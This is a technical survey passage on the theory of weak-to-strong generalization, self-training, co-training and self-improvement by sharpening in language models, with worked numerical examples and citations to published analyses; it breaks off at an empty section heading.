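A different explanation relies on how cases resemble each other. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives each case a set of neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a text. Loosely, data have *expansion* if every set of cases that is not too large has noticeably more neighbours outside it. The paper defines expansion between two groups of cases, A and B. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B, the neighbours of U make up a share of A that is more than c times U's share of B.

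Suppose a teacher labels nine film reviews, all truly positive, and wrongly calls three of them "negative". The reviews form three clusters of three paraphrases, with one wrong label in each cluster. A student that always gives paraphrases the same answer contradicts one label in a cluster by answering "positive" and two by answering "negative". It therefore fits the labels best by answering "positive" every time, which is correct for all nine reviews even though it contradicts a third of the labels.

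Now suppose that the three wrongly labelled reviews and one correctly labelled one are paraphrases of each other, while the other five have only correctly labelled neighbours. In the cluster of four, wrong labels outnumber correct ones three to one, so the student gets all four reviews wrong. It contradicts only one of the teacher's nine labels, but it makes four mistakes to the teacher's three.

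The theorem applies within each true class, here the positive reviews, and there the teacher's error rate α must be below one half. Let d be the share of labels that the student contradicts. If it answers every case the same way as all the neighbours of that case, its true error is at most

d + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here c measures expansion from correctly labelled cases to wrongly labelled ones, so any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled cases must have a proportionate share of wrongly labelled neighbours. The student must also fit the labels reasonably well, with d at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4, and q must be below ¾(1 − 2α). In the first set of reviews, c can be any number below 1, and the bound is about 17%, half the teacher's error. In the second set, five of the six correctly labelled reviews have no wrongly labelled neighbour, so the condition fails.

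Real models sometimes answer a case and its paraphrase differently. Such cases add a term to the bound. A stricter form of expansion allows for a student that answers most cases the same way as most of their neighbours.

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on real film reviews with a crude teacher, which labels a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurs more often and gives no label if neither does. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more, so they trained a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Among the negative reviews that the teacher labelled, measured expansion was 0.85, and error fell from 11% for the teacher to 4% for the student in the worst of five runs. Among the positive ones, expansion was 0.50, and error rose from 33% to 35%. On reviews the teacher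 left unlabelled, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Disagreement with the teacher lowers the bound on error in Charikar and colleagues' theorem but raises it in this one. The two are consistent because neither implies that disagreement by itself reduces error. In the bracket example and the first set of reviews, the student fits the labels as closely as its class permits, and the remaining disagreement is on examples the teacher labeled wrongly. Any further disagreement would be the student's own error.

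### The objection that students copy errors

A large model can represent a small model's mistakes, so its hypothesis class may not force it to disagree with the small model. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that plain fine-tuning on weak labels is a poor method in that case. They treat the untuned strong model as a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas, each with its own linear rule. The goal is to make the model use one target concept, which the weak teacher has, but with a flawed version of its rule.

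Fine-tuning pulls the student towards the labels, while limits on training hold it near its starting point. If λ is the strength of that second pull, the student's expected squared error is at least

(teacher's squared bias + λ² × untuned model's squared bias)/(1 + λ)²

plus a further term that is never negative. At λ = 0 the student inherits the teacher's whole bias. If both squared biases are 1, no choice of λ brings the error below 0.5, however many labels there are. The student may still beat its teacher, but it cannot approach the truth. This doesn't contradict the misfit theorem. The student here can choose any linear rule, including the teacher's flawed one, so at λ = 0 nothing stops it from fitting the mistakes.

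They use the weak labels only to show the strong model the intended concept. They put a few of the teacher's question-and-answer pairs into the strong model's prompt, have the untuned strong model answer the remaining questions, and fine-tune it on its own answers. In one test, the teacher, Falcon-7B, was supposed to answer like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne in pirate style. GPT-3.5, given other pirate answers as examples, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

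Somerstep and colleagues prove that the chance of the strong model picking the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. A weaker teacher slows the fall but doesn't stop it. The proof assumes that the strong model already contains the right concept and treats the examples as independent evidence.

In a test with GPT-4o-mini as the student and Llama 2 7B as the teacher, GPT-4o graded the student's answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. Training on the refined labels gave scores of 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style. Training through an intermediate model gave 3.8 and 8.4, so the student learned the errors along with the style. Adding the strong model's own answers to the training data, as a substitute for the confidence term, gave 7.9 and 2.4, so the student kept the content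 but lost most of the style.

On mathematics problems, plain fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5 less accurate, while refined labels improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, even refined labels helped little. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that weak labels should be credited with a gain only if the student beats both its teacher and its own untuned version. Burns and colleagues' PGR doesn't compare the student with its untuned version. In their experiments, the largest models came close to the fine-tuned ceiling on many language tasks with just five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, so part of the recovered gap may reflect how little instruction those models needed.

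The objection also applies to models that learn to reason from a weaker model's output. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that a student rewarded for matching the teacher's probabilities for each word can at best match the teacher, or a target derived from it. The paper instead adjusts the student's updates using the direction in which the weak model changed during its own training.

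### Limits on the gain

The teacher's quality limits how good a student can get, even when the student doesn't copy everything. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and whose strength depends on their width. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error falls tenfold, the student's falls a hundredfold. Better training can't improve this rate, because it matches a lower bound that Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

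The amount of training can matter as much as the teacher. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), teacher and student use the same class of linear functions and the same training rule. The student outperforms the teacher only if the number of pseudo-labels is in an intermediate range, because it learns too little from too few and picks up the teacher's noise from too many. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Oh, Song and Yun found a similar pattern for small image-type networks with plentiful data, where the student corrects labels early in training but can lose accuracy later. In both cases, a limit on training plays the role that a restricted class plays in the misfit theorem, but the right limit has to be found without true labels.

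A difference between the teacher's data and the student's can also remove the gain. A teacher may rely on a *spurious correlation*, a clue that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it, such as the background of a photograph. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, show that with enough pseudo-labels the student always improves if the cases where the clue misleads are as common in its unlabelled data as in the teacher's labelled data. If the proportions differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference and may vanish. It consistently helped to retrain the student on the cases where it was most confident.

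### What the student contributes

In every account where the student beats its teacher, something keeps the student from fitting all of the teacher's mistakes. This may be prior knowledge from pretraining, a restricted class of rules, or a limit on training. None of these is certain to exclude the mistakes the student needs to avoid.

Suppose loads are spread evenly between 0 and 1 tonne, the true critical load is 0.9, and the student knows from earlier records that the critical load is either 0.2 or 0.9. A teacher with its cut at 0.7 is right on 80% of loads. The cut at 0.9 contradicts 20% of its labels and the cut at 0.2 contradicts 50%, so the student chooses 0.9 and is always right. If the teacher instead follows the old manual, with its cut at 0.5, it is right on 60% of loads. The cut at 0.2 then fits the labels better, so the student chooses it and is right on only 30% of loads. In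 both cases the student's prior knowledge is correct and the teacher beats chance.

Boosting has no such reversal on its training set as long as the weak learner keeps its edge, because the gain comes from true labels. In weak-to-strong training, the student receives only the teacher's labels. True labels enter earlier, when the teacher learns its task and when the student is pretrained on human text, but none of them are used to check the student's choice. When the old manual is the teacher, the student can choose a cut only by its agreement with the manual's labels, which is 70% for the wrong cut and 60% for the right one.

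## Training on one's own labels

In weak-to-strong training, the student can gain because it differs from its teacher. In self-training, the teacher and the student are the same model, so the labels contain exactly the mistakes the model already makes. Some theorems show a model improving anyway, but each relies on an assumption about how the answers relate to the cases instead of true labels.

### Labels that the model already fits

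Suppose a classifier h labels a large set of new cases, and ERM then looks for the rule that best fits those labels. Whatever its true accuracy, h fits its own labels perfectly, so ERM can't find a rule that fits them better. Other rules in the class may fit equally well, but the PAC guarantee, with h in place of the true function, implies that given enough pseudo-labels, the new rule probably disagrees with h on at most a share ε of cases. Adding more pseudo-labels only brings the new rule closer to h, as with the cut at 0.5 tonnes that labelled a million loads.

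Mixing in a few true labels may not help. Amin and colleagues point out that ERM keeps getting a case wrong as long as its wrong labels outnumber its correct ones.

AdaBoost also reproduces the errors in its training labels. Suppose a complicated classifier h labels 1,000 cases, 400 of them wrongly, and the weak learner returns simple rules that have an edge of 0.1 on these labels. After 346 rounds, the weighted vote matches all 1,000 labels, including the 400 wrong ones. The weighted errors and margins during training look just as they would if the labels were true. With more cases and more rounds, the vote converges to h.

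*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model answers the questions in its fine-tuning data and is then trained to prefer the reference answers to its own. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on a public leaderboard from 58.1 to 63.2 without new human data. The method is not a closed loop, because the reference answers, which the paper treats as human-written, enter training in every round, much as AdaBoost uses the same true labels in every round. Chen and colleagues also prove that training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the reference answers.

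Self-training can improve a model only if the training objective rewards something besides agreement with the model's own labels, and there is a reason why this extra reward favours the truth.

### What unlabelled cases leave open

Unlabelled loads show how often each load occurs, but not whether the bracket held. If every true answer were reversed, the unlabelled data would be the same. A learner that has only these data would therefore return the same rule in both situations. The rule's error rates in the two situations add to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

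Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) note in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that a learner without labels can at best sort cases into the right groups, without knowing which class each group represents. The number of ways to match class names to groups grows with the number of classes, reaching about 3.6 million for ten classes.

One reliable label is enough to choose between a rule and its complement, but it is less obvious how many of the other labels unlabelled data can replace. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied this in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* by giving the learner complete knowledge of the distribution D, which is more than any unlabelled sample could provide.

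For thresholds, knowing D saves at most about half the labels. A program that doesn't know D can put its cut at the heaviest load that held, and then needs ln(1/δ)/ε tests, or 300 for 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. A program that knows D can put the cut where it halves the probability between the heaviest load that held and the lightest that broke, and needs at most ln(2/δ)/(2ε) tests, or 185. The saving approaches a factor of two as δ shrinks, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no method can do noticeably better.

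The shape of D makes no difference as long as D is smooth. We can make any smooth distribution uniform by stretching some parts of the load scale and compressing others, and this doesn't change the number of cuts. Clear clusters in D therefore don't make learning easier unless the learner also knows something about where the answers change.

When no rule in the class is perfect, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, both for thresholds and for unions of intervals. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that the same holds for every class. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) presents a result in the other direction, so the general question is less settled than the results for thresholds suggest. Darnstädt and colleagues also note that the reduction can be dramatic under an extra assumption that links the distribution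 of cases to the true rule.

### Co-training

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) assume that each case has two descriptions, or *views*, and that either one is enough to determine the answer. For a web page, one view could be the words on the page and the other the words in links that point to it. They also assume *conditional independence*, meaning that among pages with the same true answer, the words on a page give no information about the words in the links.

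Under these assumptions, a learner that starts with a slightly useful predictor on one view can reach any desired accuracy without further labels. This requires only that the rules for the other view belong to a class that some algorithm can learn from labels with random noise.

For example, suppose the workshop wants to know which brackets are cracked, and half of them are. One view is the tone a bracket makes when someone taps it, and the other is a photograph. A simple rule based on the tone is right 65% of the time, both for cracked brackets and for intact ones. Co-training then works as follows:

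1. The tone rule labels a large number of brackets.
2. A program learns to recognise cracks from the photographs, using these labels.
3. The resulting photograph rule labels brackets for a program that learns from tones.

The tone rule's errors are systematic because it repeats the same mistake whenever it receives the same tone. But within each group of brackets, intact or cracked, the photograph gives no information about the tone, so from the photographs alone the wrong labels look like random classification noise with η = 0.35. Since 1 − 2η is 0.3, the program needs about 1/0.3² = 11 times as many labels as it would if all were correct. These labels are free as long as there are enough brackets to tap and photograph. If the photograph rule reaches 99% accuracy, the noise in step 3 is only 1%, and the tone program needs only about 4% more labels than it would with true ones.

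The starting predictor can be much cruder than this. Suppose 22% of a set of web pages are course pages, and the word "handouts" appears on 20% of the course pages and 5% of the others. A predictor that answers "course page" only when the word appears is right 78.5% of the time, while always answering "no" is right 78% of the time. It mislabels 80% of course pages and 5% of other pages. Blum and Mitchell prove that a program can still learn from labels with unequal noise rates if the two rates add up to less than 100%, because it can equalise them by changing some labels at random. Here, it would change 43% of the "no" labels to "yes", which makes both noise rates about 46%. Learning from these labels takes about 136 times as many examples as learning from true ones.

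Co-training is the closest to boosting of all the results on learning without labels. Both turn a small edge into any desired accuracy, and both have to keep one rule's mistakes from misleading the next. Schapire's construction uses true labels to find the mistakes and rebalance the examples. Co-training relies on the independence of its two views instead, so it doesn't need to find the mistakes. It also needs only one predictor with an edge on one distribution, whereas boosting needs a learner that finds an edge on every distribution.

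In return, the theorem makes a very strong assumption about the data, that a bracket's tone and photograph are independent among intact brackets and also among cracked ones. Suppose a rule for tones and a rule for photographs agree on every bracket. Among intact brackets their answers are independent, and independent answers can always agree only if they never vary. The pair must therefore give one answer for all intact brackets and, by the same argument, one answer for all cracked ones. Only four pairs can do this: the true rules, their complements, "always cracked" and "always intact". The unlabelled data thus rule out every other pair, and the weak predictor only has to select one of the four. Blum and Mitchell say that their theorem can be read as a reason to doubt that the assumption is plausible.

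Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on the task of finding course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They trained two simple classifiers, one on page text and one on links, starting with three course pages and nine other pages as labelled examples. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the one page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and these pages were added to the training set for both. The combined classifier's error, averaged over five runs, was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The page-text classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. Blum and Mitchell chose the one-to-three ratio to match the true proportions of course and other pages, so the ratio also gave the classifiers outside information.

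### When the two views share errors

Suppose 30% of the brackets are painted, and the paint both deadens the tone and shows in the photograph. The tone rule is right on 84% of the unpainted brackets and only 20% of the painted ones, which averages 65%. If the photograph program can represent a rule that depends on paint, it fits the labels best by answering correctly on every unpainted bracket and wrongly on every painted one. Its accuracy then levels off at 70%, however many brackets the tone rule labels. A tone program that can detect the paint will learn the same mistakes from the photograph rule. The two rules may then agree on every bracket, although 30% of their answers are wrong.

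Co-training can tolerate some dependence between the views. The true rule still fits the labels best if the tone rule is right more than half the time among brackets that look alike in the photographs. This is the condition for Massart noise. If the two views are identical, co-training amounts to a classifier training on its own labels, and Blum and Mitchell note that the views may provide no useful information.

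### Consistency between neighbours

A photograph and a slightly altered copy of it are also two views of the same bracket, though far from independent ones. Wei and colleagues proved that such pairs can still correct pseudo-labels, under three conditions:

- The starting classifier is wrong on less than a third of the cases in each class.
- The data have expansion by a factor of more than 3. Within each class, any set of cases no larger than the set of mistakes, taken together with its neighbours, is more than three times as large as the set alone.
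- The classes are well separated, so that only a small share μ of cases have a permitted alteration that changes the true answer.

Training then minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: how often the new classifier contradicts the pseudo-labels, and how often it changes its answer when a case is slightly altered. The new classifier's error is at most

2/(c − 1) × starting error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

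Here c is the smaller of two numbers: the expansion factor, and one divided by the largest share of mistakes in any class. With a starting error of 10% in every class, an expansion factor of 6 and μ = 0, the new error is at most 4%. If μ is 0.5%, the bound rises to 5.2%.

The 4% comes from counting the pseudo-labels that the new classifier contradicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases have wrong pseudo-labels, and the classifier always gives neighbours the same answer. If it kept 30 of the wrong labels, those cases and their neighbours would number at least 180. At most 100 of these have wrong pseudo-labels, so the classifier would contradict at least 80 correct ones. It would also contradict the 70 wrong labels it corrected, for a total of at least 150. The true rule contradicts only 100, so it would fit better. The same count with other numbers shows that the best-fitting classifier can keep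 at most 20 wrong labels. It can also make at most 20 new mistakes, because each one adds a contradiction, so it makes at most 40 errors in 1,000 cases.

Under these conditions, the starting model is no longer the best fit to its own objective. Every set of mistakes has correctly labelled neighbours, so a model that makes mistakes must label some neighbouring cases differently. The consistency term penalises these differences, which allows the method to find mistakes without true labels.

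It can't find mistakes that fill an isolated cluster, just as the student couldn't correct the cluster of film reviews in which wrong labels outnumbered correct ones. If one supplier's intact brackets look unlike any others and the model calls all of them cracked, its answers are consistent, so training doesn't change them.

Under a stronger expansion assumption, a classifier can recover the classes without pseudo-labels. If every set of up to half a class expands by a factor of more than 1, it is enough to train the classifier for consistency, provided that it assigns enough cases to each class. Its error is then at most a small multiple of μ. The recovered classes have no names, and pseudo-labels are one way to supply them.

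### Self-training on two clouds of data

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) makes a more specific assumption about the shape of the data. Each class forms a cloud of points that is densest at its centre and symmetric in every direction. The two clouds have the same shape and size, and the classes are equally common. The best classifier is then a flat boundary halfway between the centres, at right angles to the line that joins them.

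The method starts with some other flat boundary. At each step, it labels a new batch of points by which side they fall on, then turns the boundary slightly away from the points, giving the closest ones the most influence. This tends to turn the boundary towards the emptier region between the clouds. The method also keeps the classifier's weights at a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the loss just by making the classifier more confident in the same answers.

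If the starting error is below a certain constant, about d/ε² unlabelled points in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to come within ε of the best possible error. When the clouds are far enough apart, finding a suitable starting boundary takes a number of labelled examples proportional to d. That number doesn't depend on ε, so any further accuracy comes from unlabelled data.

The "weak learners" in the title must be much more accurate than those in boosting. For Gaussian clouds, the constant that limits the starting classifier's error rate is at most about 0.16%, so the theorem requires a classifier that is right more than 99.8% of the time. No classifier can be that accurate unless the centres are nearly six standard deviations apart. Self-training may well succeed from less accurate classifiers, but the proof doesn't cover them.

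The proof needs an accurate starting classifier because wrong pseudo-labels move the boundary in the wrong direction, and their effect must be weaker than that of the correct ones. Frei and colleagues also describe an earlier theorem by Chen and co-authors, under which self-training teaches a classifier to ignore a spurious feature, but only if the starting classifier did not rely on it much.

If the starting classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time, the method would converge to a classifier that always gives the opposite of the best classifier's answer. The method uses only the distances of points from the boundary, so reversing all the starting classifier's answers reverses all the final classifier's answers.

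For Gaussian clouds, clustering methods can find the best boundary from about d/ε unlabelled points without a starting classifier, but they can't determine which label belongs to each side. The starting classifier is needed only for that one bit of information, because the rest comes from the unlabelled data and the assumed shape of the clouds.

### Clusters that do not match the classes

Many methods that learn from unlabelled data put the boundary between classes where the data are sparsest. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can go wrong even when each class forms a single cluster. If two equally common classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 2 apart, the best boundary is where the data are densest. If one curve is wider than the other, the sparsest point between them may lie to one side of the best boundary. Putting the boundary at that point raises the error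 by about a quarter in one of their examples and doubles it in a more extreme one. Choosing the boundary that makes the fewest errors on a modest number of true labels (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) would avoid this.

The clusters may also be unrelated to the correct labels. Suppose the workshop has two testing machines, so half its loads are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 tonnes and the other half between 0.6 and 1 tonne. If the critical load is 0.7 tonnes, a starting cut at 0.72 is wrong on 2.5% of loads. Moving the cut into the gap between the clusters raises the error to 12.5%. The unlabelled loads would look the same if the critical load were in the gap, so the learner can't detect the mistake from them.

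Even when clusters match the answers, the saving in labels may be limited. Ben-David and colleagues consider a strong form of the assumption, in which every cluster has a single best answer. They show that unlabelled data then reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most about the data's dimension. A learner still has to learn each cluster's answer.

### What can be checked without labels

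Ben-David and colleagues criticise assumptions of this kind because there is no reliable way to check whether they hold. Unlabelled data can expose some failures, but it can't fully test any of these assumptions.

| Assumption | What unlabelled data can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The two views are independent given the answer | Whether the views are independent given some yes/no property | Whether that property is the answer |
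| Either view is enough to determine the answer | That at least one of two rules is often wrong, if they often disagree | Whether two rules that agree are right |
| Slightly altered cases keep their true answer | How often the model changes its own answer | Whether the true answer changes |
| Each class has expansion | How closely cases are connected, given a good model of their distribution | Whether the connected groups lie within single classes |
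| Each class is a symmetric cloud | Whether the data form two such clouds | Whether the clouds are the classes |
| The starting model is accurate enough | Nothing, without further assumptions | Whether it is even better than chance |

Disagreement between two rules gives a lower bound on error. If they disagree on 20% of cases, one of them is wrong on each of those cases, so at least one rule has an error rate of 10% or more. In the example with painted brackets, the two rules never disagree, but their shared mistakes could still be detected because paint would make the tones and photographs correlated even among brackets that received the same answer.

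Expansion is difficult to measure even with labels, because it is a property of the whole distribution and the examples in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore examined images from BigGAN, an image generator, because they could search everything it could produce. For images that a classifier got wrong, they found correctly classified images much closer than any in a training set of 100,000 generated images. This supports the expansion assumption for the generator's images, but only indirectly for real photographs.

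The knowledge behind the third assumption in the table usually comes from whoever designs the training. A designer who treats two paraphrases of a question as neighbours is asserting that they have the same answer. One such decision can add information about the truth in millions of cases with little effort, but a wrong decision affects all of them.

Starting accuracy is the easiest condition to check with a few true labels. If the tone rule gets 65% of about 100 labelled brackets right, the workshop can be 99% confident that the rule beats chance. Frei and colleagues' theorem for Gaussian clouds requires a starting error below 0.16%. To be 95% confident of meeting that requirement, the workshop would need to test the starting classifier on nearly 1,900 labelled cases without finding a mistake.

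## How a model can gain by judging its own answers

A model already fits its own labels, so training on all of them changes little. But it can instead grade its answers and train only on those it grades highly. The grades come from the same model, so this process still uses no outside information.

### What processing cannot add

A basic result of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, limits every closed loop. The *mutual information* I(A; M) measures how much knowing M reduces uncertainty about A. Let A be the correct answers, M the starting model and X the unlabelled questions. A closed loop computes its final model M′ from M, X and random numbers that have nothing to do with A. Therefore

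I(A; M′) ≤ I(A; M, X)

The final model can't contain more information about the answers than the starting model and the questions contained together. If the workshop has never tested a new make of bracket, and nothing in the model's training text bears on the bracket's critical load, the model can't learn that load by grading its own answers.

But this is a limit on information, and a model can become more accurate without gaining any. For example, the question "What are the prime factors of 8,633?" determines its own answer, so there is no information to add. Suppose a model answers "89 and 97" once in 50 tries and gives wrong factors otherwise. If it can multiply reliably, it can check each answer, keep the one whose product is 8,633, and train on it.

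Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat self-improvement as a computational problem. In their view, a model has "hidden knowledge" that doesn't show up in a single answer, and training makes that knowledge easier to reach.

### The claim that closed loops must fail

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues for a much stronger conclusion, that a model trained more and more on its own output must degenerate. In his theorem, each round draws a finite number of samples from the current model and fits the next model to them. Rare outputs missing from the sample drop out, so the *entropy* of the model's output, a measure of its variety, is expected to fall. From this and the data-processing inequality, Zenil concludes that no growth in intelligence is possible.

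Neither step determines what happens to accuracy. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, its answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to zero if it learns to answer correctly every time. So on a question with one right answer, improvement also lowers entropy.

Zenil's loop doesn't improve accuracy either, because nothing in it favours the right answer. On average, 60% of the samples are correct, so the expected accuracy of the next model is still 60%. If chance eventually eliminates one of the two answers, the remaining answer is right with probability 60%. The theorem doesn't cover a loop that grades its samples and discards some of them.

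In a separate remark on grading, Zenil argues that a learned verifier would collapse in the same way and that a model would exploit a simple fixed one, so only a formal, executable test of the truth avoids the problem. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns a model refitted to its own samples, and a verifier can stay fixed while the generator trains. Elsewhere, Zenil grants that more computation can uncover a useful rule in unchanged data, and claims only that recursive training does not by itself provide a way to improve.

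He also reports a toy experiment with 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. The program had a list of 11,250 candidate rules and saw the first eight bits of a sequence. In the closed loop, it repeatedly used its current rule to predict a bit, then added that bit to its evidence. After 14 rounds, it predicted 54% of later bits correctly, about the same as at the start. When the added bits came from the true sequence instead, accuracy reached 99% with randomly chosen positions and 100% when the program chose the positions.

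The closed loop's result was almost inevitable, because a rule always agrees with its own predictions, so the added bits never gave the program a reason to switch rules. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, and the other two versions received up to 14 true bits after the first eight. The experiment shows that true observations help, but it doesn't test self-judging, because the closed loop never compared its answers or rejected any.

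### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues start by observing that language models are often better at recognising good responses than at producing them. One reason comes from complexity theory. A language model writes one word at a time, so it can easily compute the probability of a given response by multiplying its words' probabilities. But the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, and finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case.

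*Greedy decoding*, which chooses the most probable word at each step, doesn't always find the most probable response. Suppose a response starts with "held" with probability 0.6 and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, or starts with "broke" with probability 0.4 and has only one continuation. Greedy decoding chooses "held" and ends with a response of probability 0.2, although the response starting with "broke" has probability 0.4.

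A *self-reward* is a score for a response that depends only on the starting model. It could be the response's probability, the grade the model gives the response when asked to judge it, or the share of the model's other responses that reach the same answer. *Sharpening* is any process that shifts a model towards the responses with the highest self-reward.

The theorems use the simplest self-reward, log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x. Let y\*(x) be the response with the highest probability. A new model is *(ε, δ)-sharpened* if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it returns y\*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. A δ just below 1/2 is enough in practice, because greedy decoding finds any response with more than half the total probability, since each of its words has more than half the probability at its step.

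How hard sharpening is depends on *coverage*, which is how much probability the starting model already gives to the best responses. Huang and colleagues measure it by the coverage coefficient

C = E[1/π(y\*(x) | x)]

where the average is over prompts. A response with probability p takes 1/p samples on average to appear, so C is the average wait for the best response. A few very poorly covered prompts can dominate it. If the best response has probability 1/50 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, C is about 10,000.

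### When the best answer has probability 1/50

The simplest sharpening method is filtered fine-tuning. For each prompt, the model generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest self-reward. Training then fits a new model to the kept responses.

Suppose a model gives the best answer to a question probability 1/50 and each of 98 other answers probability 1/100. If it draws N samples and selects the one it gives the highest probability, it selects the best answer whenever that answer appears among the samples. This happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N, compared with 2% for a single sample.

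| Samples | Chance that the model selects the best answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 150 | 95% |
| 228 | 99% |

Voting would need about 4,000 samples to pick this answer 99% of the time, because it has to estimate from counts which answer is most common. Sharpening uses the model's probabilities directly, so the best answer only has to appear once.

If every prompt were like this one, C would be 50 and 228 samples per prompt would be enough for 99% success. For a target of ε = 1%, the general guarantee requires more samples per prompt, on the order of (C/ε) ln(2/δ), or 5,000 ln(2/δ) when C is 50. It requires more because the best response may be much rarer than 1/50 on some prompts even when C is 50. But it can be rarer than 1/5,000 on at most 1% of prompts, since a larger share would alone push the average, C, above 50.

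The number of prompts needed is of order ln|Π|/(δε), where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from. Multiplying the two gives a total number of samples of order

C · ln|Π| · ln(1/δ)/(δε²)

leaving out the small dependence on the allowed chance of failure. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that only samples responses from the starting model and reads off their probabilities. In the worst case, such a method needs about C · ln|Π|/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, so filtered fine-tuning is close to optimal when δ is a constant. A variant that draws more samples for harder prompts avoids this bound and reduces 1/ε² to 1/ε.

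The guarantee assumes that one of the available models can reproduce the output of sampling and selecting. This assumption may not hold, because the new model has to produce in one attempt what the old one found by searching.

### Reinforcement learning and exploration

Reinforcement learning can also sharpen a model by rewarding it for responses with a high self-reward and penalising it for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

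With β = 0.1, the power is 11. In the example, the best answer starts with twice the probability of each rival, so it ends with 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much and has about 95% of the total probability. If each rival starts with probability 1/60 instead of 1/100, the best answer is only 1.2 times as likely as each rival at the start, and with the same β it ends with just 11% of the total.

The guarantee for reinforcement learning therefore requires a *margin*, meaning that the best response must be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other. The number of samples needed grows as 1/γ². Filtered fine-tuning doesn't need a margin, because the model can compute which of two sampled responses is more probable, however close they are. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of needing only two responses per prompt, though it needs more prompts.

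Both methods, as described so far, learn only from responses that the starting model generates. Suppose a response consists of 40 independent yes/no choices, and the model favours one option in each with probability 0.6. The best response takes the favoured option every time, so its probability is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million, and sampling will practically never produce it. But we can find it in 40 comparisons by changing one choice at a time and keeping whichever version the model gives the higher probability.

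Reinforcement learning can exploit such structure through *exploration*. It samples responses from the current model throughout training, with a bonus for trying responses whose reward is still uncertain. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed then depends on how hard the class of models is to explore, instead of on C. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to rescaling, this number grows polynomially with d, while filtered fine-tuning can need exponentially many samples.

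This result still requires a margin, and the algorithm must be able to look up the probability of any response it chooses. Huang and colleagues call the linear case stylised, because anyone who knew the model's parameters could sharpen it just by rescaling them. With exploration, the target is still the response that the starting model rates highest.

### When the highest-rated answer is wrong

These theorems don't guarantee that the highest-rated response, y\*(x), is correct. If the answer with probability 1/50 is wrong and the correct answer is one of those with probability 1/100, perfect sharpening lowers the chance of a correct answer from 1% to zero. Over many questions, a fully sharpened model's accuracy equals the share of questions on which its highest-rated response is correct, much as the accuracy of voting levels off at the share on which the most common answer is correct.

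The highest-rated response can be wrong even when most responses are right. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer to an arithmetic problem through 100 different written solutions, each with probability 0.6%, and gives one short wrong response with probability 2%. The model is right at least 60% of the time, so a vote would pick the correct answer, but sharpening by probability selects the short wrong response.

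Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested the method without any training. They sampled up to 50 responses per question and selected the most probable. This did better than a single random sample for every combination of model and task, and better than greedy decoding for at least one model on each task. In some cases, though, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was that the model was too weak on the task for its probabilities to be a good guide. Another was that short responses tend to be more probable, so the selection favoured responses that skipped the reasoning. Self-rewards that corrected for length or used a majority vote generally gave larger gains.

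They also found that correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination they examined. This comparison pools different questions, so part of the difference may arise because models are more confident and more often right on easy questions. The gains from selecting among responses to the same question are better evidence that the self-reward can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. In a few combinations, fine-tuning on the selected responses also raised accuracy.

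### The gap between generating and verifying

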